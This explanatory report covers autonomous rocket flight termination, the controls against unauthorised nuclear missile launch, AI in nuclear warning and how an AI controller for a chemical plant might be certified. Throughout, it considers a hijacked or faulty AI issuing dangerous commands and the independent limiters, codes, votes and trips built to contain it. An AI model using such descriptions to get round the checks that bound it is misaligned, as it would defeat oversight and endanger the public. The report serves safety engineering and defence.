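None of these checks helps when the crew intends to fire the engines but keep the rocket on the ground. On 30 June 2024, the Chinese company Space Pioneer ran a static fire of its Tianlong-3 rocket's first stage near the city of Gongyi. The structure connecting the stage to the test stand broke, and the stage took off. Its onboard computer shut down the engines, and it fell and exploded in hills about 1.5 kilometres away. The company reported no injuries and said it had cleared the area beforehand.

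The ignition was authorised, and the barrier that failed was mechanical. No inhibit, software check or launch director could have held the stage down once the connection gave way. The automatic shutdown probably limited how far the stage flew, and the empty ground around the stand protected people when it came down. Like the undersized relief valve at Louisville, the connection was a physical barrier that could not handle the load it faced.

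### How a rocket ends its own flight

For decades, a safety officer on the ground watched each rocket's track and sent a radio command to destroy it if it strayed. An autonomous flight safety system makes this decision on board the rocket. Space Launch Delta 30's *Flight Termination System*, guidance from the Space Force unit that runs the California range, gives 1 October 2025 as the deadline for space launch users of both ranges to switch. It cites resilience, cost and the need to handle more launches as reasons. The Air Force Safety Center's *Vandenberg Safety Team Earns Highest Rating, Sets Standard for Space Launch Safety* describes the technology as mandatory for most launch vehicles.

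The system repeats four steps throughout the flight:

1. It measures the rocket's position and speed, typically with satellite navigation and with inertial sensors, which track motion without any outside signal.
2. It calculates where the rocket would land if its thrust stopped at that moment. Engineers call this the instantaneous impact point.
3. It compares that point, and other measurements, with limits that engineers loaded before launch.
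4. If the rocket has broken a limit, the system ends the flight.

In its simplest form, with a flat Earth and no air, the distance to the impact point is *v*h × (*v*u + √(*v*u² + 2*gh*)) / *g*, where *v*h is the horizontal speed, *v*u the upward speed, *h* the altitude and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. A rocket 30 km up that is climbing at 600 metres per second and moving horizontally at 500 metres per second would land about 80 km further on.

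The impact point moves much faster than the rocket. If the same rocket's sideways speed increases by 20 metres per second every second and it keeps climbing at the same rate, three seconds later its impact point is about 92 km from where it started. The rocket has moved less than 2 km sideways. A boundary meant to protect a town therefore has to lie well short of the town, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires operators to allow for the delay between the breaking of a limit and the system's response.

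The regulations also require the system to end the flight if its tracking data becomes invalid and the rocket could go on to break a limit. The system must also act before the rocket reaches conditions that could disable the safety system itself, such as a violent tumble.

A flight termination system may end the flight by firing explosive charges that split the rocket open, or by closing valves to cut off liquid propellant. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which the main American test ranges share, covers both methods.

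"Autonomous" here means only that no person has to send the command. Like the countdown sequencer, the system follows fixed rules and is not learned AI. As with a reactor's trip, the same limit applies whether a jammed nozzle or a hijacked guidance computer sent the rocket off course. This protection depends on keeping the flight safety system separate from other software. The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021), a guide for licence applicants, includes a sample requirement that bars such software from the system's memory and processor.

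### Missing a dangerous flight and ending a good one

Part 450 limits the expected number of casualties among the general public to 0.0001 per launch, or one casualty per 10,000 launches. For example, a new rocket might have a one in 20 chance of straying towards a populated area, where it would kill or seriously injure 0.1 people on average. Without a flight safety system, the expected number of casualties would be 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, which is 50 times the limit. With a system that works 999 times in 1,000, the figure would fall to 0.000005, a twentieth of the limit.

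Aborting a healthy flight mainly means losing the rocket and its payload, but it can also endanger people. Breaking up a rocket over a city might do more harm than letting it fly on, so operators have to set limits that prevent aborts from raising the overall risk to the public. Later in a flight, a rocket may be able to complete a useful mission, and an abort may no longer make a serious accident much less likely. Under certain conditions, the regulations then let the operator stop relying on flight abort, which removes the chance that a late fault will destroy a healthy rocket.

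Engineers can reduce the chance of missing a dangerous flight by accepting a higher chance of ending a good one, or the reverse. In a hypothetical system with two independent units, each unit has a one in 1,000 chance of making each error.

| Arrangement | Misses a dangerous flight | Ends a good flight |
|---|---|---|
| Either unit can end the flight | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 500 |
| Both units must agree | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

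Given the casualty figures above, the public is much safer if either unit can act on its own. The owner of an expensive satellite might prefer to require both units to agree, which is one reason to leave the choice to a regulator or a range rather than to the launch company alone.

After the safety system correctly decides to destroy a rocket, the explosives also have to break it up. On its first full test flight, from Texas on 20 April 2023, SpaceX's Starship lost several engines, then lost steering and began to tumble. SpaceX said that the autonomous system issued the destruct command and the explosives fired as expected. The rocket still held together for about 40 seconds before breaking up over the Gulf of Mexico. No one was injured.

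The sensors, rules and detonators all worked at that launch, but the charges didn't break up such a large rocket quickly enough. If the engines had still been pushing it towards land, its impact point could have moved a long way in 40 seconds. The FAA closed its investigation that September with 63 corrective actions, including further analysis and testing of the flight safety system.

### If the rule file is wrong

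The limits for each flight are in a file called the mission data load. This file has to change whenever the route does, so engineers have to test each new version. An error in it can make the system fail even when the hardware works perfectly.

If the file leaves out a boundary, the system will let a rocket fly on towards the area that the boundary would have protected. In the earlier example, the expected number of casualties rises back to 0.005. If a boundary lies across the planned route, the system will destroy a healthy rocket as soon as its impact point crosses the line. A second unit carrying the same file would make the same error in either case.

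Space Launch Delta 30 has separate guidance on validating the mission data load file, with a timeline and a set of test cases. Engineers can find a misplaced boundary by simulating thousands of good and bad trajectories with the file and checking when the system acts. The tests can miss an error if they are based on the same mistaken map or route as the file. An independent team that starts from the original safety analysis is more likely to notice it.

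The crew also has to check that the file on the rocket is the one that passed. For firmware (software built into a device), Space Systems Command suggests a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. Accidental damage to the file almost always changes that number. But if an intruder replaces both the file and the recorded checksum, the two will still match. A digital signature is harder to forge if the signing key is on a computer the intruder can't reach.

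### From software to a licence

An operator seeking approval for an autonomous system has to satisfy both the FAA and the range. Space Launch Delta 30's June 2026 guidance includes a certification roadmap, a table for checking compliance with the range standards, and requirements for what safety staff see on their screens during a launch. The range and the operator first tailor the standards to the rocket by agreeing which requirements apply and which need changing. The operator then has to show that the finished system meets the tailored standards.

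Section 450.141 requires operators to identify any software or data that could endanger the public. This includes the mission data load and would also include an AI model's learned parameters.

Engineers then decide how critical each item is. For hardware, they combine the severity of an accident with its probability. For software, the FAA replaces probability with the degree of control, meaning how directly the software can cause or prevent the accident. One set of categories the FAA accepts for degree of control comes from a military standard. The examples below are illustrative.

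| Category | What the software can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Control hazardous equipment when nothing else can safely intervene | Flight safety system with no ground command |
| Semi-autonomous | Control hazardous equipment, with time for an independent safeguard to act | Tank pressure control, with a separate relief valve |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issue a command that something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | Ignition command behind hardware inhibits |
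| Influential | Inform a decision, though no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | Display of long-term equipment trends |
| No safety impact | Neither control hazardous equipment nor supply safety information | Countdown clock for spectators |

Software needs more rigorous development and testing if it has more control or if its failure would have worse consequences. An applicant can also skip classifying its software and treat all of it as highly critical, though the FAA warns that this may be overly conservative.

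A team independent of the developers must do some of the testing of safety-critical software, and no one may approve their own work. Where Space Systems Command requires independent verification, it normally excludes anyone from the developer's company. Operators must also control which version of the software is in use. At the ranges, a board that includes a safety engineer must approve each change before it takes effect.

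Even good testing can miss a bad requirement, because a program that correctly enforces an incomplete list of limits can pass its tests and still fail in flight. The FAA calls deficient requirements the largest single factor in the failure of software and computing projects. Its sample requirements include one as basic as using metric units.

Section 450.145 adds a reliability target for the flight safety system when a foreseeable failure of the rocket would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average if it happened. The onboard part of the system must have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, and so must any part on the ground. If both parts have to work and each only just meets the target, the whole system has a reliability of about 0.998, so removing the ground part removes one source of failure.

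Showing a reliability of 0.999 through testing alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, so the regulation asks for suitable design and analysis as well as tests. Operators also have to monitor the vibration, heat and other stresses on the equipment in flight to check that their tests were harsh enough. But the reliability figure does not measure whether the limits are in the right place or whether a destroyed rocket breaks up as planned.

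### Where learned AI would fit

The rules would make it hard to certify learned AI for a launch or abort decision, although they do not ban it by name. Space Systems Command requires tests of safety-critical software to run every statement at least once and take every branch. Such tests reveal a lot about ordinary code but little about a neural network, because a single input can run almost all the code without showing how the network would respond to other inputs.

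An AI that only advised the launch director could still mislead them. The FAA uses the category "critical informational" for software faults that produce false information an operator could not readily recognise as false. A fault that made a model wrongly summarise thousands of sensor readings as "ready" could easily fall into this category, particularly if the director had no time to check them.

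There is little public evidence that anyone has let a learned model give the final "go" for a launch or decide to destroy a rocket, and there is no well-documented case in the public record for 2025 and 2026. Space Launch Delta 30's 2026 guidance lists documents on fixed-rule autonomous systems but none on certifying a learned model. Companies may use AI in design, scheduling or fault-finding without giving it any authority over a launch.

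### Intruders at a launch range

Public launch-safety rules address faults in much more detail than intrusions. Section 450.141 covers unintended operation of software but doesn't mention deliberate interference. Space Systems Command's chapter on computers covers security mainly in optional notes. One suggests designing systems so that their operators can't make unauthorised changes. Another suggests consulting security staff if a safety system might be vulnerable, and says that safety software must take priority over any security measure that would endanger people.

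NIST takes a similar view of industrial plants. Designers therefore need security measures that don't slow an emergency response, such as physical isolation and checks completed before launch.

The short treatment means that outsiders can't judge how well a range would withstand the AI-assisted intrusions that have reached industrial equipment in laboratories. It doesn't show that ranges are poorly defended. Military networks have their own security rules, and ranges have good reason not to publish their weaknesses. No intruder is publicly known to have ignited a space rocket or steered one off course.

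Autonomous flight safety changes what an intruder could attack. A rocket that needs no destruct command from the ground can omit the radio receiver for it, so nobody can destroy the rocket with a forged command. Some designs may keep the link, since the FAA's sample requirements include accepting an abort command from the ground at any time. The mission data load and the navigation signals become more important targets. Invalid tracking data can require an abort, so interference with satellite navigation might destroy a healthy rocket even if it could not make it dangerous. Inertial sensors reduce this risk.

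The 2025 edition of the Range Commanders Council's standard also drops a requirement that autonomous systems be able to output their software remotely. Its summary of changes doesn't include a reason. Remote output could help a crew confirm that the right software is on board, but it is also another connection to protect. Without it, the crew needs some other way to check the software before launch.

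## What prevents an unauthorised missile launch?

A space launch team can hold a countdown at the first sign of trouble because a delay does fairly little harm. A failed launch is more serious for a government that relies on nuclear missiles to deter attack, since an enemy who expected the missiles to fail might be more willing to strike first. Engineers therefore have to build a weapon that always works when someone with authority orders its use and never works otherwise.

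This section mostly covers the Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, because the United States has published its general principles. The codes and much of the equipment are secret, so outsiders can judge the design better than how well it works.

### Always and never

Measures that make an accidental launch less likely usually also make a deliberate launch harder. Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*, gives the example of maintenance, when workers fit extra pins or set switches by hand so that the missile cannot launch. Leaving these safeguards in place every day would make the missiles safer, but someone would have to visit each silo to undo them before a launch, which would take minutes to hours.

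Backup equipment makes an unauthorised launch harder to prevent. A president's order can reach the launch control centres by telephone, satellite or radio, and if one centre fails, another in its squadron can take over its missiles. Each extra route makes a real order more likely to get through, but it must also be protected against forged orders.

Engineers can balance the risk of an unauthorised launch against the risk of failing to carry out a real order by choosing how many crews must agree. Suppose, using invented figures, that five crews share control of some missiles. Each crew has a one in ten chance of being out of action when a real order arrives, and a one in 1,000 chance of sending a launch command without an order over the same period.

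| Crews that must agree | A real order fails | A launch happens without an order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 200 |
| 2 | About 1 in 2,200 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | About 1 in 120 | About 1 in 100 million |
| 5 | About 2 in 5 | 1 in a million billion |

The last column assumes that the crews make mistakes independently. A forged order that looked genuine to one crew would probably look genuine to all five, and then requiring more votes would hardly help.

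The military measures part of the "always" side by estimating the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step needed to commit the weapon. The estimate draws on tests that include simulated launches twice a year. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* points out that nobody combines this figure with the reliability of the weapon, so the overall probability is unknown.

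### The surety standards

Nuclear surety is the American term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) lists four standards, each of which calls for "positive measures":

1. A weapon that is in an accident, or that an aircraft jettisons, must not produce a nuclear explosion.
2. Nobody may deliberately prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon except under emergency war orders or when a competent authority directs it. (Prearming is an early step that readies a weapon for arming.)
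3. None of those steps may happen by accident, either in normal conditions or in abnormal ones that could credibly occur.
4. The weapons must be adequately secure.

A hijack would violate the second standard, and a malfunction would violate the third. Positive measures can be design features, procedures or guards, and the military accepts that they cannot guarantee safety absolutely. The Department of Energy, which shares responsibility for the weapons, requires a mix of physical design and controls on people.

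The Pentagon has updated its nuclear weapons surety standards to cover digital threats. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, an official says the standards had not changed in substance since 1960.

### From the order to the missile

A launch crew acts on orders, which arrive as coded messages. The crew checks each message against codes it already holds to confirm that the order came from someone entitled to give it. Borja reports that the president's own code allegedly exists only in physical form, not on any computer. If so, an AI that had taken over a communications network could imitate the format of an order but could not look up the code.

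Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical codes. Two trained people must be present, each able to recognise a wrong action by the other. This protects against one disloyal or confused officer, but protects less well if both see the same false message.

Control centre crews also lack some of the many separate codes needed to arm, target and launch a missile, according to Borja. Many warheads have their own coded lock, called a permissive action link. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), such measures are meant to allow authorised use while preventing or delaying unauthorised use. A delay can be enough if it gives guards time to recover a stolen weapon.

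A launch normally requires commands, or "votes", from crews in two separate control centres. Each centre has primary control of about ten missiles, and a second centre monitors the commands it sends. A hijacker who controlled everything in one centre would still need another crew, miles away, to act.

The United States also keeps its missiles aimed at the ocean, so that one launched by accident would not hit another country. Crews can quickly change the target, so the policy barely reduces readiness, but it would also do little to stop a hijacker. Borja quotes a critic who calls it "little more than public relations".

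### Software that waits for a person

The Air Force manual applies the same principles to software. It requires a deliberate human action to initiate every "critical signal", meaning any signal that prearms, arms, launches or releases a weapon. For example, designers should avoid a system that prearms a weapon unless the operator stops it, because a distracted operator could then let the weapon prearm.

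The software must receive two separate human confirmations that nobody could give by accident before it sends the final, irreversible signal. Cancelling takes only one action, and commands that make the weapon safe have priority over all other messages. The program must not store the prearming signal in a directly usable form. It may assemble the signal only after an operator acts, and must overwrite it after sending it. An intruder who copied the whole program would therefore not find a working signal in it.

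The manual treats the failure of a launch signal to get through as a reliability problem, and the failure of a cancellation to get through as a safety problem. One solution it suggests is a small separate device that turns off every critical function if it stops receiving a regular "keep alive" message from the main computer. This works much like the simple backup in run-time assurance, and the job is easier than on a chemical reactor because a missile in its silo is usually safest when nothing happens.

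### Searching the code for sabotage

A single successful test can show that software launches a missile after a valid order, but it is much harder to show that the software never launches one without a valid order. A 64-bit message has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a computer testing a million per second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. Analytic Design Laboratories, a company that proposed tools for this work, says engineers conventionally call such negative requirements untestable.

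The Air Force uses nuclear safety cross-check analysis, in which a separate team examines any software that can start, affect or validate a critical signal. The team reads the source code and runs the program. It must confirm that the software does what it should when authorised, and nothing else.

Unlike most software reviews, this one looks for malicious code as well as accidental errors, so its rules allow for the possibility that the developer is a saboteur. The review team must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer, and cannot belong to the same company. It writes its own tests and keeps them secret. Its fault reports should not reveal which test found a fault, since a saboteur could use that information to hide the next fault better. If a fault looks deliberate, the team reports it directly to the Air Force Safety Center. The developer must wait at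 least three years before hiring a former member of the team to work on the same program.

At the end, the team rebuilds the program from its source code and compares the result, bit by bit, with the version the developer delivered. This would expose code secretly added after the review. It might not expose a corrupted compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions, because both copies could contain the same hidden flaw. The manual therefore tells developers to buy such tools in ways that conceal their use in nuclear weapons.

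A learned model would fit badly into this process. Under the manual, data files and parameters count as software if they affect how a weapon operates, and reviewers should be able to audit the source code easily, which they could not do with a neural network's parameters.

### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the country's land-based force at the time. The crews received error messages and "launch facility down" warnings, according to *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (Los Angeles Times, 2010). *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that the outage lasted nearly 45 minutes. Security forces took several hours to check all 50 sites.

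The squadron's five control centres take turns transmitting, and one had begun transmitting in the wrong time slot, which jammed the channel for all five. Borja cites an analysis that traced the fault to a circuit card that had shifted out of place in that centre's computer.

The crews could no longer monitor or command the missiles from the ground. The loss of contact did not remove the barriers against launch, because no one gained a valid order or the missing codes as a result. Officials said that an accidental launch had been impossible, that they had found no sign of hacking, and that backup systems could have fired the missiles if the president had ordered it.

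Borja is less reassured by the backup, which includes an aircraft that can command the missiles if the ground centres are destroyed. The backup preserved the ability to launch during the outage, but the ground centres, which normally block commands from the aircraft, couldn't do so. Anyone trying to forge such a command would have had one less barrier to overcome, though they would still have needed the codes.

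The outage was also avoidable. Investigators recommended changes after a similar fault in 1998, but the Air Force never made some of them. It spent more than $10 million on improvements in 2011.

President Obama ordered a review of the missiles' vulnerability to cyberattack in 2010, but its conclusions are classified. In 2013 a Pentagon advisory board found that nobody had done a full cyber inspection of the nuclear arsenal. Borja argues that neither old equipment nor isolation from the internet is enough protection. In 2008, for instance, a computer worm reached the Pentagon's secret networks, probably on an infected USB drive. New missiles may contain more commercial parts with complicated supply chains.

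Borja does not claim that a hacker could launch a missile, and none of the weaknesses she describes would by itself let an attacker retarget and fire one. Some could reveal useful information, though, and help from an insider would lower the barriers considerably. The outage is good evidence that one loose part can disconnect 50 missiles from their crews, but much weaker evidence about whether an intruder could defeat the launch codes.

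### Where AI could enter

According to *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), nuclear command already uses some older forms of AI, but today's deep-learning models are a larger and different problem. Machine learning could in principle have a role at any of four points.

| Role | What a wrong or hijacked AI could do | What could still stop the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Report an attack that is not happening, or miss a real one | Separate sensors, and people who doubt the report |
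| Advice to commanders | Make a launch look like the only reasonable choice | The judgement of the president and advisers |
| Message handling | Delay or corrupt a real order, or try to forge one | Other communication routes; for a forgery, codes the AI does not have |
| Launch | Send a launch command without an order | Codes and votes outside the AI's control |

A hijacked AI in the last role could cause a launch without an order, which the codes, the two-person rule and the cross-check analysis exist to prevent. A false warning, by contrast, can lead a president to give a real order. The message would be authentic, the codes would be correct, and the crews would be doing their job by carrying out the order, so none of the launch barriers would detect the mistake.

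A false warning set off launch preparations in 1980, without modern AI. On 3 June, a screen at a US Strategic Air Command post showed Soviet missiles approaching, and more appeared within seconds. Bomber crews were told to start their engines, and other crews prepared missiles for launch. People then noticed that the number of incoming missiles on the screen was changing with no sensible pattern, and concluded that the warning was false. They might not have caught a more convincing error or a deliberate forgery.

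The short time for a decision makes this worse, because US policy allows a president to launch within a few minutes of a warning, before the attacking missiles arrive. Supporters of the policy argue that an enemy gains less from striking first if US missiles can leave their silos in time. Borja argues that the policy also makes computer faults much more dangerous. If a president planned to wait for confirmation from outside the warning system, a false alarm would matter less, but some US missiles might be lost in a real attack.

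### Would AI make warnings more reliable?

Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could help by combining satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than analysts can, and by comparing the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones. It could also detect unusual patterns in the readings that point to a faulty sensor. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Rautenbach (2022) writes in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* that AI might also reduce human error and bias in a crisis.

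Agahi notes that a model that detects a launch may still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat. Engineers also have no recordings of a large nuclear attack to train on, so they must rely on tests and simulations. Because real attacks are rare, even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms.

Borja reports that US warning satellites detect about 8,000 infrared events a year, about 200 of them missile launches. Suppose an AI never misses an attack but mistakes one in 10,000 of the other 7,800 events for one, and the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 a year. The AI would raise a false alarm about every 15 months, and only about one alarm in 780 would be real. If it mistook one in a million of those events for an attack, false alarms would come about once in 128 years, but still only about one alarm in nine would be real.

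Defenders of AI could fairly reply that a hundredfold fall in false alarms is a large gain, and that people working without AI face the same odds. The 1980 alarm supports this, since software that recognised the fault might have dismissed the alarm sooner. But automation bias could undo part of the gain. Officials who had seen no false alarm for decades might come to trust the system too much, and they would have only a few minutes to overcome that bias.

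Agahi points to the 2026 war against Iran, in which the US military used AI to find targets much faster. A strike on a school in the town of Minab on 28 February killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The strike shows the danger of acting on poorly checked intelligence, whether or not AI helped choose the target.

A possible compromise is to let AI question a warning but never raise one. This would suit finding faulty sensors, provided that officials could still see the original readings. But a hijacked AI could dismiss a real attack as a fault, which would also worry a military that wants its missiles always to work. The evidence so far supports using AI to check individual sensors more than using it to give a president a single verdict on whether an attack is under way.

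### Promises of human control

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the government to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, a US defence law made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's order requires positive human actions.

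The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to launch, so it would still allow AI to produce the warning a president relies on. The 2022 policy also covers actions that inform the decision, but a later administration can replace it without Congress's approval. The law is harder to change, but it does not specify how to test whether an AI has weakened a safeguard.

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), it calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons have been eliminated. Resolutions of this kind do not bind states. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that every nuclear-armed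 state opposed the resolution or abstained. The United States and Russia voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States already had its own law on human control, so a vote against the resolution was not necessarily a vote for automated launch.

The split remained a year later. On 4 December 2026, at a UN conference, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, and warned about AI in command systems. 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

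The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements now need to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. For example, states might agree that a warning from a machine-learning model must never reach a president without confirmation from a separate sensor. Such a promise would be hard to verify, because a state would have to reveal something about the warning and command systems it most wants to keep secret.

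## What must be proved before an AI is given control?

A company that wants to connect an AI controller to its plant usually begins with a trial. The trial can show that the controller works in ordinary conditions, but it would have to run far longer than any company can wait to show that dangerous failures are rare.

### How much a faultless trial proves

Suppose a controller fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures an hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is *e*^(−λ*T*). If it completes a *T*-hour trial without failing, engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have given it less than a 5% chance of doing so. Setting *e*^(−λ*T*) to 0.05 gives the upper limit on the failure rate, λ = 2.996/*T*, or about 3/*T*.

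The 35-day trial at ENEOS Materials lasted 840 hours, so it showed only that the failure rate was below about 0.0036 failures per hour. A controller that failed every 12 days on average would still have had a 5% chance of passing. The four years of operation since then are much stronger evidence. If the company is right that the model caused no problems, and the model stayed the same, those roughly 35,000 hours rule out an average of more than one failure every 16 months.

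IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in process plants, lets a company assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously as rarely as once in 11 years (0.00001 times an hour), but no more rarely. Testing would have to run for 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure to show that an AI controller is equally reliable. One such failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years. Ten plants could collect 300,000 hours in under four years, but only if they ran the same model on the same job in similar conditions.

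Some tasks, such as restarting a plant, are so rare that reliability has to be measured per attempt instead of per hour. A controller that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 0.999^*n* chance of succeeding *n* times in a row, which falls below 5% at 2,995 trials. A company therefore needs 2,995 trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a controller is at least that reliable. A plant that restarts twice a year would provide eight trials in four years, and eight successes would show, with the same confidence, only that the chance of failure per restart is below about 31%.

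These figures hold only if future conditions resemble the test conditions, and an attacker can choose conditions that do not. Suppose a model gives a dangerous command for one in a million combinations of sensor readings. Testing 2,995 random combinations would have a 0.3% chance of finding a dangerous one, but an attacker who discovered one could use it every time.

Conventional software has a similar problem, because a design fault causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. The IEC's draft standard *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) accepts that engineers generally cannot calculate the probability of such failures, and instead lets them claim a target failure rate if they have met all its requirements for design, testing and maintenance. The lowest rate it allows for a single safety system in continuous use is one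 dangerous failure in a billion hours, which would take about 340,000 years of testing to confirm.

### Building a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Part of the safety case for an AI that adjusts the stirred reactor's temperature setpoint might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
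| The AI cannot set a temperature above 95°C | Mathematical proof of the limiter, and tests on the real PLC | A login that lets the AI change the limiter |
| The mixture is stable at 95°C | Laboratory measurements of the heat it gives off | A reaction that nobody tested for |
| A separate trip stops the reactor if it overheats | Regular tests of the sensor, logic and valves | A trip that staff left in bypass |
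| Operators can run the reactor without the AI | Timed drills | Loss of practice |

The last column shows staff what to keep checking after the AI goes into service. It also separates claims about the AI from claims about the equipment around it, which are usually much easier to support.

A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. They had treated the safety case as paperwork, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. A company whose AI controller has run well for several years could easily make the same assumption.

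### Evidence that does not depend on waiting

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input. It works best on simple programs. Suppose the reactor's limiter passes on any setpoint up to 95°C and replaces anything higher with 95°C. There are only two cases to check, and the output is 95°C or less in both. The proof therefore covers every request the AI could make, including those made under a hijacker's control.

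The proof does not show that 95°C is the right limit, that the temperature sensor is accurate or that nobody can replace the limiter. Engineers can also prove some properties of small neural networks, but the calculations become much harder as the networks grow. For a large model, verifying only the limiter is usually more practical.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests can find problems that a proof leaves out. Engineers connect the plant's real controllers to a simulated reactor, so they can jam a simulated valve or delay a signal without endangering anyone. Such a test might show that a slow network connection delays the AI's commands enough to make the temperature swing.

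ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, gives the most detailed international advice on these tests. It recommends running the same scenarios on a model of the system, then on the actual software, then on the hardware. If the results agree, engineers need fewer physical tests. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

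They also have to test the simulator itself. TR 5469 says they should check that it suits the purpose, can reveal the faults they are looking for, has correct code and produces results that match measurements from real equipment. Physical tests are still necessary because they can reveal effects that nobody thought to simulate.

In adversarial testing, specialists try to make the system do harm. CISA recommends doing this regularly and updating the list of possible attacks, including poisoned data and inputs designed to fool a model. The company learns what to fix when an attack succeeds, but a failed attack is weaker evidence about the system's safety, because a more skilled team might have succeeded.

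A company can learn more from the exercise by giving the testers control of the AI's output from the start. The testers then try to damage a simulated reactor protected by the real limiter and safety controller. This tests whether the plant can withstand a hijack, without anyone having to find every weakness in the model.

### Claiming no safety credit

The company doesn't have to prove that the AI is reliable if the earlier risk calculation includes no credit for the AI stopping accidents and counts it as a possible cause of them.

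Suppose, very pessimistically, that the AI closes the reactor's cooling valve once a year and the operators see false readings. The safety instrumented system (SIS) and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred, so the vessel bursts once in 10,000 years. Adding a hard-wired temperature switch that also fails one time in a hundred reduces this to once in a million years. The company has to show that the SIS, relief valve and switch work and that the hijacker cannot reach them, but it does not need 34 years of evidence about the AI.

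This approach requires the company to pay for extra protection, and a poor AI might still ruin batches or trigger frequent shutdowns. It also works only if the other layers can handle everything the AI might do, which requires someone to understand the chemistry.

### What the safety standards allow

No current edition of the main process-safety standards gives engineers a complete method for letting a machine-learning model control an automatic safety shutdown. According to TR 5469, established safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid its use.

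TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but additional methods can cover what they miss. For Class III, no adequate methods were known when the report came out in January 2024. Deep-learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III.

The report also distinguishes six levels of use. The examples below apply them to the reactor.

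| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions | A model that decides when to trip the reactor |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model that looks for faults in the trip's sensors |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety function that can make automatic decisions | A tool that drafts the trip logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions by the function | A tool that helps design a fault display |
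| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A controller whose mistakes make the trip act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it | A model that reads plant data through a one-way link |

Most AI controllers would start at Level C, because a bad setpoint can push the reactor towards a trip. TR 5469 offers no accepted route for Class III technology at that level. The company would have to show that its model belongs in Class II, or restrict and separate it enough to reach Level D. At Level D, engineers can apply the usual safety methods whatever the class of AI.

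TR 5469 allows a model to keep learning in service only at Level D. At other levels, training must take place offline, because a model that keeps changing gradually becomes different from the one engineers tested.

TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are replacing it with a three-part specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The British standards body BSI says the new specification's scope includes how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The specification's examples were still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

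IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, is also being revised. IEC (2010) published the current edition in April 2010. That edition advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above, but contains little else about AI. IEC (2026) closed voting on the third edition on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

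The 2025 draft of the third edition covers Class I software, and covers Class II only in combination with TS 22440. It does not cover Class III software, although engineers may apply its safety levels to the hardware that runs such software. The draft also requires engineers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, but refers them to security standards such as IEC 62443 for the defences. The final wording may differ.

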